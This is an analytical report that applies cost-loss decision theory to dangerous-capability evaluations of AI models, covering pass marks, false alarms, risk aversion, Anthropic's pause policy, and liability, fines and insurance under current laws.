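How much uplift counts as dangerous matters at least as much as the significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a study might be designed to detect. The largest uplift reported in the published studies they list is 2.5-fold, a statistically significant result for people using Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. Opus 4 would therefore have failed if the pass mark ruled out any significant uplift, but passed if it ruled out only uplift of fivefold or more.

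Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for testing many outcomes. If a study tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level and any one significant result counts as a flag, a model that gives no help has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged. A flag would raise the probability of danger from 0.10 only to about 0.15, even if the study never missed a dangerous model. But they ask researchers to report both the corrected and the uncorrected figures, so each deployer can still choose the standard that suits its costs.

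### Precautionary flags

In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI classified gpt-5-thinking the same way, and the *GPT-5* system card also reports no definitive evidence of this. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In each case OpenAI set a cautious pass mark, because it flagged the model on evidence that did not show the model met the definition of High capability.

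Whether that was sensible depends on how OpenAI responded to the flag. For ChatGPT agent, it activated safeguards that included refusing suspicious prompts and having experts review risky requests (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also quotes an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". If such safeguards cost 5 per cent of the loss they prevent, OpenAI should use them whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent, and it should expect many of its flags to be wrong. The disappointing laboratory trial of mid-2025 models makes a false alarm look more likely here, but it doesn't show that the decision was a mistake.

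The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's willingness to classify models without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. This is good advice for low-cost safeguards, but much weaker for holding a model back, which might cost 30 per cent of the loss. Without definitive evidence, the probability of danger could be 5 per cent or 80 per cent. OpenAI could justify its filters without knowing which, but a company with α = 0.3 deciding whether to use the model would need to know.

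In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which raises the same difficulty with more expensive precautions. By launch OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, so by its own judgement this flag was correct. We can learn almost nothing about the error rates of precautionary flags in general from one flag that looks doubtful and one that OpenAI itself later confirmed.

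A cautious mark can also become so low that the test flags every new frontier model. H and F are then both 1, and following the test is the same as always protecting. That may well be the best policy for a developer with cheap filters, but it no longer needs to pay for the test. It would learn more from testing for the next level of danger, where the result could still change its decision.

### Marks that leave time to prepare

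A developer may also set a mark low because safeguards take time to build. Phuong reported in 2024 that scores on most of Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability benchmarks rose by 20 per cent in the two or three months between two Gemini models, and that a few weeks of elicitation work added roughly another 30 per cent. If both increases are proportional and safeguards take three months, the successor to a model that scores 64 today could score 100 by the time they are ready. A developer that considers 100 critical should then start building safeguards at about 64.

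The size of the margin also depends on the deployer. Suppose the odds of danger quadruple while the safeguards are being built, as they did with each generation in the earlier example. A deployer with α = 0.2 wants protection in place once the odds reach 1 to 4, so it should start building when they reach 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. This moves the deployer from the strict mark to the middle one in the table of score bands. With this margin, the deployer sometimes pays for safeguards months before any model requires them.

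A yes-or-no result is a poor guide to when models will become dangerous, because a model that is nearly dangerous and one that is far from it both pass. Phuong describes early work on a finer measure, the number of bits of human help a model needs to finish a task it can't finish alone. If that number falls steadily from one model to the next, a developer can estimate when it will reach zero. In the same talk, Phuong said very little work was being done on this.

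### When people stop listening

This report has so far assumed that deployers act on a flag whenever it is in their interest. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) ask what happens if false alarms make people less willing to act. They estimate that responding to the shepherd boy costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60, and that a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf attack is at least 10 per cent, even though up to 90 per cent of his warnings could then be false.

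Let w be the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning and q the share of people who heed it. If forecast probabilities are reliable and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average expense per unit of loss is

$$J = \frac{1}{2} - q\left[\frac{1-w^2}{2}-\alpha(1-w)\right].$$

If q doesn't depend on w, the best threshold is w = α, as before. Roulston and Smith then assume that people heed warnings more when the forecaster sets a higher threshold for issuing them. In the simplest case, q = w, and the best threshold for very small α becomes 58 per cent. They note that this is close to the 60 per cent the British Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, which would otherwise look far too high.

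For the villagers, with L = 100, a threshold of 10 per cent would save 40.5 per occasion if everyone responded, but only 4 if 10 per cent did. Raising the threshold to 59 per cent increases the saving to about 17, still less than half of what the village would save by heeding every warning above 10 per cent.

Raising the threshold helps much less when confident warnings are rare. Roulston and Smith also test forecasts that seldom give high probabilities, with users who are very intolerant of false alarms. Setting the threshold to allow for this intolerance reduces the average expense by less than 5 per cent, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings and there are hardly any. Raising the threshold would help about as little for a dangerous capability with a low base rate, tested by a method that seldom gives confident results.

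In the three-mark example, 80 per cent of the cautious mark's flags are false, compared with 43 per cent of the strict mark's. A company with C = 5, whose staff release the model unprotected when they ignore a flag, does clearly better with the cautious mark if staff heed every flag. The cautious mark stays better only while they heed its flags at least 81 per cent as often as they would heed the strict mark's. If they heeded each mark's flags as often as those flags are correct, 20 per cent of the time for the cautious mark and 57 per cent for the strict, the cautious mark would save 1.4 per model compared with never protecting, and the strict mark 3.1. Protecting every model automatically would save more, 5 per model, whether or not staff heed flags.

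The weak point of this argument is how strongly false alarms put people off. Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curve and said the real relationship was poorly understood. They add that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to the most recent false alarms. Ignoring a flag can also be rational, since a deployer with α = 0.3 should ignore flags raised under the cautious mark however much it trusts the evaluators.

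A dangerous AI model can go for years without causing harm, so people who judge an evaluation's flags by what happens next will count many correct ones as false alarms. Raising the pass mark won't do much to change their minds.

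## Rare catastrophes and deployers who cannot rely on averages

In the running case, a deployer with L = 100 and C = 5 pays 3.3 per model on average if it follows the test and 5 if it always protects. Over 20 releases that makes 66 against 100. But each release has a 2 per cent chance of putting out a dangerous model without protection, so the chance of doing this at least once in 20 independent releases is

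$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33.$$

One such miss costs as much as protecting all 20 models, so the deployer has about a one-in-three chance of paying more than if it had always protected. With C = 10 the chance is only about 6 per cent, because it takes two misses.

An average is a reliable guide to a deployer's total only over many decisions. For the deployer with C = 10, the average total over 20 releases is 92 and the standard deviation is 64. The standard deviation would fall to a tenth of the average only after nearly 1,000 releases. A road authority can make that many decisions in several winters, but no developer releases that many frontier models.

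The chance of at least one miss in 20 releases depends heavily on the pass mark. In the earlier example, it is 18 per cent with the cautious mark, 33 per cent with the middle one and 56 per cent with the strict one.

### Misses that come together

The figure of 33 per cent rests on the assumption that the test's mistakes are independent. Suppose the 20 models share a trait that may or may not impair the test, so that the hit rate is equally likely to be 1 for all of them or 0.6 for all of them. The average hit rate is still 0.8. The chance of at least one miss falls to 28 per cent, but the chance of two or more rises from 6 to about 9 per cent.

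A second miss may also do more damage than the first if people have not yet recovered. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues allow for this in *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, which compares physics-based and AI forecasts for several cities. They find that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions made about compounding losses, which often overturn conclusions drawn from forecasting skill alone.

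The same can happen in the running case. Suppose the first unprotected dangerous model costs 100, the second 200, the third 300 and so on. Over 20 releases, the average cost of never protecting rises from 200 to 390, while the average loss from dangerous models that the test misses rises only from 40 to about 48. The deployer with C = 50, which had been better off ignoring the test, is now better off following it, at an average cost of 308 rather than 390 for never protecting.

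### Lower average losses or smaller extreme ones

Stephenson, in his paper on extreme losses, works out how the total loss varies around its average. If a test flags a share w of all models and misses a share m, the variance of the total over n independent releases is

$$n\left[C^2w(1-w)+L^2m(1-m)-2CLwm\right].$$

A perfect test gives the lowest average expense, but the variance is lowest when the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are both 1, because the deployer then protects every time and always pays the same amount. For a given hit rate, the variance rises with the false alarm rate up to a point, then falls because the regular cost of protection makes up more of the total.

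His example is a month of 30 daily frost forecasts, with a base rate of 1/30, a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.1. The forecasts have an odds ratio of 10 at every threshold, so

$$H=\frac{10F}{1+9F}.$$

The average loss for the month is 1 − 0.9H + 2.9F, which is lowest at a false alarm rate of about 0.08.

Stephenson then looks at the 99 per cent value-at-risk, a measure from finance that gives the total the user has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. It is lowest at a false alarm rate of about 0.23, so a user who fears a very bad month should act on weaker warnings. The table gives exact values for his example.

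| Policy | Hit rate | Average loss per month | Standard deviation | 99% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.0 |
| Follow forecasts, F = 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3.2 |
| Follow forecasts, F = 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| Always protect | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.0 |

At F = 0.23, the user gives up nearly all of the average saving to improve the worst case. The policy with the lowest average expense has a higher value-at-risk than always protecting.

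The false alarm rate of 0.23 is only approximate. Stephenson gets it from a bell-curve approximation, which is poor with so few events, and the exact value-at-risk stays close to 2.8 for all false alarm rates from 0.2 to 0.4. The direction of the shift is reliable, though, and Stephenson finds that the shift is larger for more extreme percentiles and rarer events.

Value-at-risk can leave out very rare catastrophes entirely. If L = 100 stands for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 10,000, a deployer that follows the running test for 20 releases has a 0.4 per cent chance of that harm. This is below 1 per cent, so with C = 10 the 99 per cent value-at-risk is about 100, all of it protection costs. Expected shortfall, which averages the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, is about 4,000. A deployer worried about catastrophe should use expected shortfall, or at least choose a value-at-risk percentile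 extreme enough to include the catastrophe.

### Rarer dangers with larger losses

A deployer gains from acting on flags only if α is below the probability of danger after a flag, which is sH/w. This also limits the number of flags per dangerous model:

$$\frac{w}{s}<\frac{H}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.1 and H = 0.8, the test may raise up to 8 flags for each dangerous model. The running test raises 2.6.

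Stephenson considers this limit as the base rate approaches zero. More extreme weather is usually harder to forecast, so he expects H to approach zero too. If α doesn't, the limit also approaches zero, and a useful system has to warn far less often than events occur. At α = 0.1 and H = 0.02, for example, it can issue at most one warning for every five events.

Both assumptions matter. A rare capability isn't necessarily harder to detect, and if H stays at 0.8, the limit stays at 8 flags per dangerous model. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the test's false alarm rate would still have to be below about 0.7 per cent.

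The other assumption is that α can't shrink to zero, because the loss has a finite upper bound. Stephenson also notes that the loss may rise or fall as events become more extreme, because people are more vulnerable to extreme events but those events usually affect a smaller area. A finite bound determines what happens in the limit, but the loss could grow a great deal before reaching it. Righetti's estimates of the loss from a single biological capability span a factor of 100.

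Suppose each tenfold fall in the base rate comes with a tenfold rise in the loss, while the protection cost stays at 10 and the test's error rates don't change.

| Base rate | L | α | Average cost of following, per model | Flags per dangerous model | Chance of a miss in 20 releases | Standard deviation over 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 33% | 64 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 21 | 3.9% | 200 |
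| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 4.0 | 201 | 0.4% | 633 |

Always protecting and never protecting each cost 10 per model in every row, so the test remains useful however rare the danger is. In the last row, the test raises about 200 flags for each dangerous model, the opposite of what Stephenson's limit requires. A flagged model in that row has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, but the deployer is still right to act on the flag.

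The average hardly changes from row to row, but the standard deviation grows tenfold. In the last row, a few deployers would lose 10,000, while most would go through 20 releases without a miss and conclude that the test worked well.

### From money to utility

A deployer that might not survive a large loss shouldn't weigh it in proportion to its size. Richardson shows that the cost-loss results still hold if the user replaces money by utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for that user. With complete protection, the user should act when the probability of the event exceeds

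$$\frac{U(0)-U(C)}{U(0)-U(L)},$$

where U(x) is the utility of ending up with an expense of x. If utility is a straight-line function of money, this is just C/L. Richardson thinks that most users are probably averse to risk, and their thresholds are lower.

Take a deployer with wealth of 120 and logarithmic utility, which means that losing half of its wealth is equally bad whatever it started with. For C = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is

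$$\frac{\ln(120/115)}{\ln(120/20)}=\frac{0.0426}{1.792}\approx 0.024.$$

If this deployer went by average costs, it would protect only when the chance of danger was above 5 per cent. Because it cannot rely on averages, its threshold is lower. A model that passes the test in the running example still has a 2.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is enough that this deployer should protect even after a pass, so the test no longer helps it. Following the test has an average cost of only 3.3, but the risk makes it as bad for this deployer as a certain cost of 5.5.

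Aversion to risk brings other deployers into the range, as the same calculation shows for different protection costs.

| C | Threshold by averages | Threshold with logarithmic utility | Best policy by averages | Best policy with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.024 | Follow the test | Always protect |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.049 | Follow the test | Follow the test |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Follow the test | Follow the test |
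| 40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | Never protect | Follow the test |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | Never protect | Never protect |

The range of protection costs at which deployers gain shifts from 2.7–30.8 to 5.7–50.9. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, found a similar shift with real forecasts of the flow of the Murray River in Australia. As they made their hypothetical users more risk-averse, the forecasts' value shifted towards users with higher cost-loss ratios. The effect was minor for a yes-or-no decision about flows in the top 10 per cent, and became noticeable only for decisions about roughly the top 2 per cent, where the damage was much greater.

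Wealth matters a lot. A deployer with wealth of 1,000, the same L and C = 5 has a threshold of 0.048, and averages are a good guide.

A risk-averse deployer also can't put the average L into the utility function when the real harm would be much larger. Suppose a deployer has wealth of 12,000 and C = 5. If a dangerous model has an even chance of causing a harm of 200, the threshold is about 0.050. If it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a harm of 10,000, the threshold is 0.023. L is 100 in both cases, but the deployer should follow the running test in the first and always protect in the second.

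A test's accuracy at the dangerous extreme probably matters most to a deployer in the second position. *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio* (Matte, 2017) reports a similar result for streamflow forecasts, whose value to a risk-averse user depended closely on how reliable they were for the highest flows.

Some philosophers think that utility doesn't capture every reasonable attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a theory by Lara Buchak in which an outcome's contribution to an option's value depends partly on what else could have happened. Her theory adds a function for how willing someone is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad.

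A deployer of this kind may not have one fixed threshold. Suppose it values money linearly but squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, and C = 6. Before testing, it prefers always protecting, worth −6, to following the test, worth −6.6. Once a model has passed, it prefers releasing the model, worth −5.3, to protecting, so it abandons its plan to protect. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends the standard axioms of utility theory by arguing that people who violate them can be led through trades that cost them money and gain them nothing. A deployer that still prefers Buchak's approach would have to commit to a policy before it sees the result.

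### Losses that no finite number fits

One might object that some losses, such as the death of everyone, have no finite L. The cost-loss ratio would then be zero, and the deployer should protect every time a model passes, unless the test never misses a dangerous one.

The objection conflicts with what decision theorists call continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, continuity implies that for any outcome, however bad, you would accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest improvement. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny risk of death.

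*Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses a version of the objection from the philosopher Larry Temkin. He imagines a series of outcomes, each leaving a person one dollar poorer than the last. Risking one dollar to gain another seems fine if the odds are good enough, but risking everything for one more dollar does not. A common answer is that people are imagining far too high a chance of losing everything, and that a risk of, say, one in 10^1000 might be acceptable.

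Giving absolute priority to avoiding disaster is also impractical under uncertainty. Almost every action has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so the deployer would have to accept any other loss to reduce that chance even slightly, and could pursue almost no other goal.

A deployer can find its threshold without putting a number on L. In Richardson's method, it compares a sure outcome, paying C, with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. It considers whether it would rather pay C or accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of the disaster, then a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and so on. The probability at which its choice changes is its threshold for that protection cost.

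Past decisions can also reveal something about the threshold. If a developer could have held a model back at a cost of $10 billion, but released it while believing there was a 1 per cent chance of danger, it acted as if the loss L were below $1 trillion. This doesn't show that the decision was right, and someone who thinks the loss is infinite can reply that the developer should never have released the model, just as a very cautious person might stop crossing streets to collect $10.

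The dispute makes no difference to the value of the test when the threshold is low enough. Suppose a deployer would protect against even a one-in-a-million chance of danger. With a base rate of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, a pass could change its decision only if the miss rate were below about 7 in a million. Evaluators could establish that with 95 per cent confidence only by testing more than 400,000 independent dangerous models without missing one.

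## When the deployer does not bear the whole loss

If an attacker uses a released model to shut down a hospital network or start an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the release. The deployer may lose customers, some reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Let λ be the share of the loss that the deployer bears. It still pays the whole protection cost, so its own cost-loss ratio is

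$$\frac{C}{\lambda L},$$

while the ratio for society as a whole remains C/L.

### Bearing a tenth of the loss

If C = 5 and L = 100, society's cost-loss ratio is 0.05. This is inside the range of 0.027 to 0.308 for the test in the running case, so society gains if the deployer follows the test. A deployer with λ = 0.1 loses only 10 on average from releasing a dangerous model, so its own ratio is 0.5. A flag raises the probability of danger to 0.308, which is below 0.5, so the deployer ignores it. The average expenses per model are as follows.

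| Deployer's policy | Deployer's expense | Everyone else's expense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore flags | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Follow the test | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

By ignoring flags, the deployer saves 0.5 for itself and costs everyone else 7.2.

After a flag, the deployer's expected loss without protection is λ × 100 × 0.308. It protects if this is more than 5, which requires

$$\lambda > \frac{0.05}{0.308} \approx 0.16.$$

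A deployer that bears 16 per cent of the loss therefore makes the same choices as one that bears all of it. The law doesn't have to make the deployer liable for the whole loss, and nobody needs to know λ precisely. The minimum share rises with the cost of protection, reaching 65 per cent at C = 20. Above C = 30.8, even a deployer that bears the whole loss should ignore a flag.

A penalty for releasing a flagged model without protection can also change the deployer's choice. With λ = 0.1, protecting after a flag costs 5 and releasing costs 3.1 on average, so any penalty above 1.9 is enough if the deployer is certain to pay it. If the authorities catch only one such release in four, the penalty has to be above 7.7.

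### Passes that are not good enough for the public

The opposite problem arises when protection costs very little. If C = 1, society's ratio is 0.01, which is below the range, so the public would want protection even after a pass. A rule that lets deployers release every passing model without protection is then too lax.

A deployer that bears a fifth of the loss has a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, which is below the base rate, so without a test it would protect every model. With the test, it stops protecting models that pass. Its average expense falls from 1 to 0.66, but everyone else, who had been losing nothing, now loses 1.6 per model. A test can therefore make other people worse off even when the deployer is free to ignore the result. In this example, that happens whenever the deployer's share of the loss, λ, is between 0.1 and 0.37.

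The simplest remedy is to require the protection regardless of the test result. Based on the earlier estimates, the newest misuse classifiers may be cheap enough for this.

### If a rival would release anyway

A deployer that cares about the whole loss may still have a reason to ignore a flag. Suppose that, with probability r, another deployer will release an equally dangerous model without protection, and that the harm will then happen whatever the first deployer does. Protection can prevent only (1 − r)L on average, so the ratio becomes

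$$\frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

With α = 0.1, an even chance of such a release raises the ratio to 0.2. The deployer leaves the range once r exceeds 1 − 0.1/0.308, or about 0.68. This can happen even if no single rival is especially reckless. Five independent rivals that each have a one-in-five chance of releasing give an r of 0.67, just below the threshold, and a sixth raises it to 0.74.

Protection prevents a loss only if the deployer's model is dangerous, so r has to be the probability of a rival's release given that the deployer's model is dangerous. A careless rival may add little to r if its models are far behind.

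The formula also assumes that a second dangerous model adds no harm, which is less plausible for opportunistic misuse than for an attack by one determined group. If the rival's release would cause only half the harm, even a rival certain to release raises the ratio only from 0.1 to 0.2, and the deployer should still act on flags. If the rival arrives six months later, protection can still prevent harm during those six months. If the protection is a delay, its cost may also stop after six months, so the ratio may hardly change.

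If a deployer has rivals and also bears only a share λ of the loss, the two effects multiply, and its ratio is C/(λ(1 − r)L). With C = 5 and L = 100, a deployer that bears half of the loss has a ratio of 0.1, and one that bears all of it but has r = 0.8 has a ratio of 0.25. Both act on flags, but a deployer that bears half of the loss and has r = 0.8 does not, because its ratio is 0.5.

### Anthropic's policy on pausing

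Anthropic used the argument about rivals when it dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that from 2023 the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, replaced this with narrower commitments. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the cost-loss model, the first part of this argument corresponds to a high r and the second to a high C, both of which raise the ratio.

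The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which have a low r. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, and it would delay until it matched them.

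Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, whatever other companies do. These are among its cheaper protections, so keeping them unconditionally makes sense in the cost-loss model. If the classifiers cost a thousandth of the loss they prevent, the company should act on a flag unless r is above 0.997.

The conditions for a delay are harder to judge. With α = 0.1, a company should delay after a flag unless r is above 0.68, so it doesn't need clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. With α = 0.25, the limit falls to 0.19, and a condition close to Anthropic's is reasonable. People who agree about the rivals can therefore disagree about the policy if they disagree about α, the cost of a pause relative to the loss it would prevent. The policy gives no figure for either the cost or the loss.

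Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was never absolute, because an escape clause let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change in starting point matters most when nobody knows r.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

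Karnofsky (2026), who led the change, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy created enormous pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, with little public benefit in his view. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but such pressure could reduce the benefit of testing. In the C = 5 example, following the test saves society 6.7 per model compared with never protecting. If pressure turned a random half of the flags into passes, the saving would fall to about 3.4. That would still be better than ignoring every flag, so this argument supports independent testing at least as much as it supports dropping the commitment.

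The critics mostly object to the loss of a binding promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable itself. On LessWrong, one critic of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had relied on the promise, even in choosing careers. A public commitment acts as a penalty because a company loses trust if it breaks it. If the company can rewrite the commitment first, it faces only the penalty for rewriting. In the C = 5 example with λ = 0.1, that penalty would have to be more than 1.9 to change what the deployer does after a flag.

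Williams and Freund thought that a pause might have prompted others to act, which would lower r. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, which would raise r. They came to a more positive view overall, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred honesty about that.

Karnofsky doesn't accept that Anthropic is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint would do little to lower r. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about setting an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many people join the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have turned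 them down over it. This would lower both r and the net cost of the practice, but the evidence is his own account.

Anthropic has since moved some way back towards pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. In late November the company paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

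Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe this sort of policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. The November decision doesn't clearly prove him wrong, since no flag triggered it and six weeks is much less than the years he feared the old policy might require. It does provide some evidence about C, the cost of acting. Amodei described the delays as costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have expected the pause to ruin the company.

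### Requiring everyone to act on a flag

Suppose the law requires every deployer to protect after a flag but lets it choose whether to protect after a pass. The table shows the average gain or loss per model for deployers that each bear a tenth of a loss of 100 and would otherwise do what is best for themselves.

| Protection cost C | Choice after a flag without the rule | Deployer | Everyone else | Society |
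|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Release | −0.5 | +7.2 | +6.7 |
| 20 | Release | −4.4 | +7.2 | +2.8 |
| 50 | Release | −12.2 | +7.2 | −5.0 |

The rule makes the deployers with C = 5 and C = 20 worse off, but other people gain more than these deployers lose. At C = 50, both the deployer and society as a whole are worse off. The rule has no effect at C = 1, because that deployer already protects after a flag. To gain anything there, the public would need a stricter rule that also requires protection after a pass, which would cost the deployer 0.54 and save everyone else 1.8.

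A general rule can also help deployers that want to be careful, because it binds their rivals. If it lowers r from 0.8 to 0.5, the ratio of a deployer with α = 0.1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the deployer willingly acts on flags. Amodei's proposed legislation would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations and let regulators block releases, and even internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. An American law of this kind would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the law would lower r mainly during that time.

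But binding every deployer isn't always worth the cost. Suppose several deployers have equally dangerous models, each can protect at a cost of 10, and the harm will happen once if any of them releases without protection. After a flag, the expected loss is 30.8. If there are two deployers, protection costs 20 in total, which is less than the expected loss, but with four it costs 40, which is more. A regulator therefore has to compare the expected loss with the industry's total cost of protection. If each additional release adds its own harm, the case for binding all four is stronger.

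### Liability, fines and insurance

Lawmakers can also leave the choice to the deployer and change what each option costs it. Liability raises λ by making the deployer compensate victims. A fine raises the cost of releasing a flagged model without protection. The table shows what three deployers do after a flag, starting from λ = 0.1 and L = 100.

| Rule | C = 5 | C = 20 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
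| None | Release | Release | Release |
| Liability for half the loss | Protect | Release | Release |
| Liability for the whole loss | Protect | Protect | Release |
| Fine of 2 | Protect | Release | Release |
| Fine of 27.7 | Protect | Protect | Release |
| Mandatory protection | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| Best for society | Protect | Protect | Release |

A fine of 27.7 works as well as full liability here because it equals the other nine tenths of the expected loss after a flag. To set it, a regulator has to estimate L and the probability of danger but doesn't need to know each deployer's protection cost. A much larger fine would have the same fault as mandatory protection, because it would make the deployer with C = 50 protect too.

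Liability has an advantage over a fine for ignoring flags when a model passes the evaluation. A deployer with C = 1 that is liable for the whole loss expects to lose 2.7 by releasing a passing model without protection, so it protects, as the public would want. The fine has no effect after a pass, and it gives the deployer a reason to avoid being flagged, which is the pressure Karnofsky described. A deployer that has to pay for misses has more reason to want an accurate test.

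Liability also weakens the argument that a rival would release anyway. Suppose a deployer with C = 10 is liable for the whole loss its own model causes, and one rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model. If an attacker is equally likely to use either model, the deployer expects to pay for half the harm if it releases. Its ratio is 0.2, inside the range, even though its decision no longer affects whether the harm happens. With three such rivals, it expects to pay for only a quarter, and its ratio of 0.4 is too high for it to act on flags.

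The main weakness of liability is that a deployer can't pay more than it has. Suppose L = 100 stands for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 10,000. A deployer with C = 5 will act on a flag only if it expects to pay at least 1,625 if the harm happens. A company worth 500 would go bankrupt first. Its expected financial loss from releasing a dangerous model is at most 5, which is no more than C, so it has no financial reason to protect even if it is certain the model is dangerous. The victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which may be hard with open weights.

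Compulsory insurance can partly solve this problem because the deployer pays the premium before any harm occurs. If the deployer is liable for the whole loss and the insurer sees the test result, a fair premium for release without protection is 30.8 after a flag and 2.7 after a pass. A deployer with C = 20 would then protect after a flag and buy insurance after a pass. If the insurer doesn't see the result, it must charge everyone who releases without protection an average premium of 10. The same deployer would then buy insurance every time and ignore the test.

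Insurance doesn't raise λ by itself. If the law makes the deployer liable for only a tenth of the loss, the fair premium after a flag is 3.1, which is too low to make even the deployer with C = 5 protect. For the largest catastrophes, the insurer might not be able to pay either.

### Fines under current laws

Illinois has enacted fines that are small compared with the possible losses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York also cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to DLA Piper (2026).

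Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

The next table compares these limits with the penalty needed when C is 5 per cent of L and the deployer bears a tenth of the loss.

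| Loss L | Penalty needed | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, later violation | EU, turnover of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.9 million | Too low | Enough | Enough |
| $10 billion | $192 million | Too low | Too low | Enough |
| $100 billion | $1.9 billion | Too low | Too low | Too low |

For a loss of $100 billion, the EU's limit would be high enough only for a developer with a turnover above about $64 billion.

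The comparison overstates the effect of both laws' fines because it assumes that ignoring a flag breaks the law and that the deployer is certain to pay the maximum. Neither law directly requires a deployer to protect after a flag. The Illinois duties concern safety frameworks, disclosure, whistleblowers and audits, so a fine affects the decision only if the release breaches one of them. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. That fine is closer to the penalty in the cost-loss model, but the Commission has to act first. Neither fine makes the deployer compensate victims, so λ stays the same.

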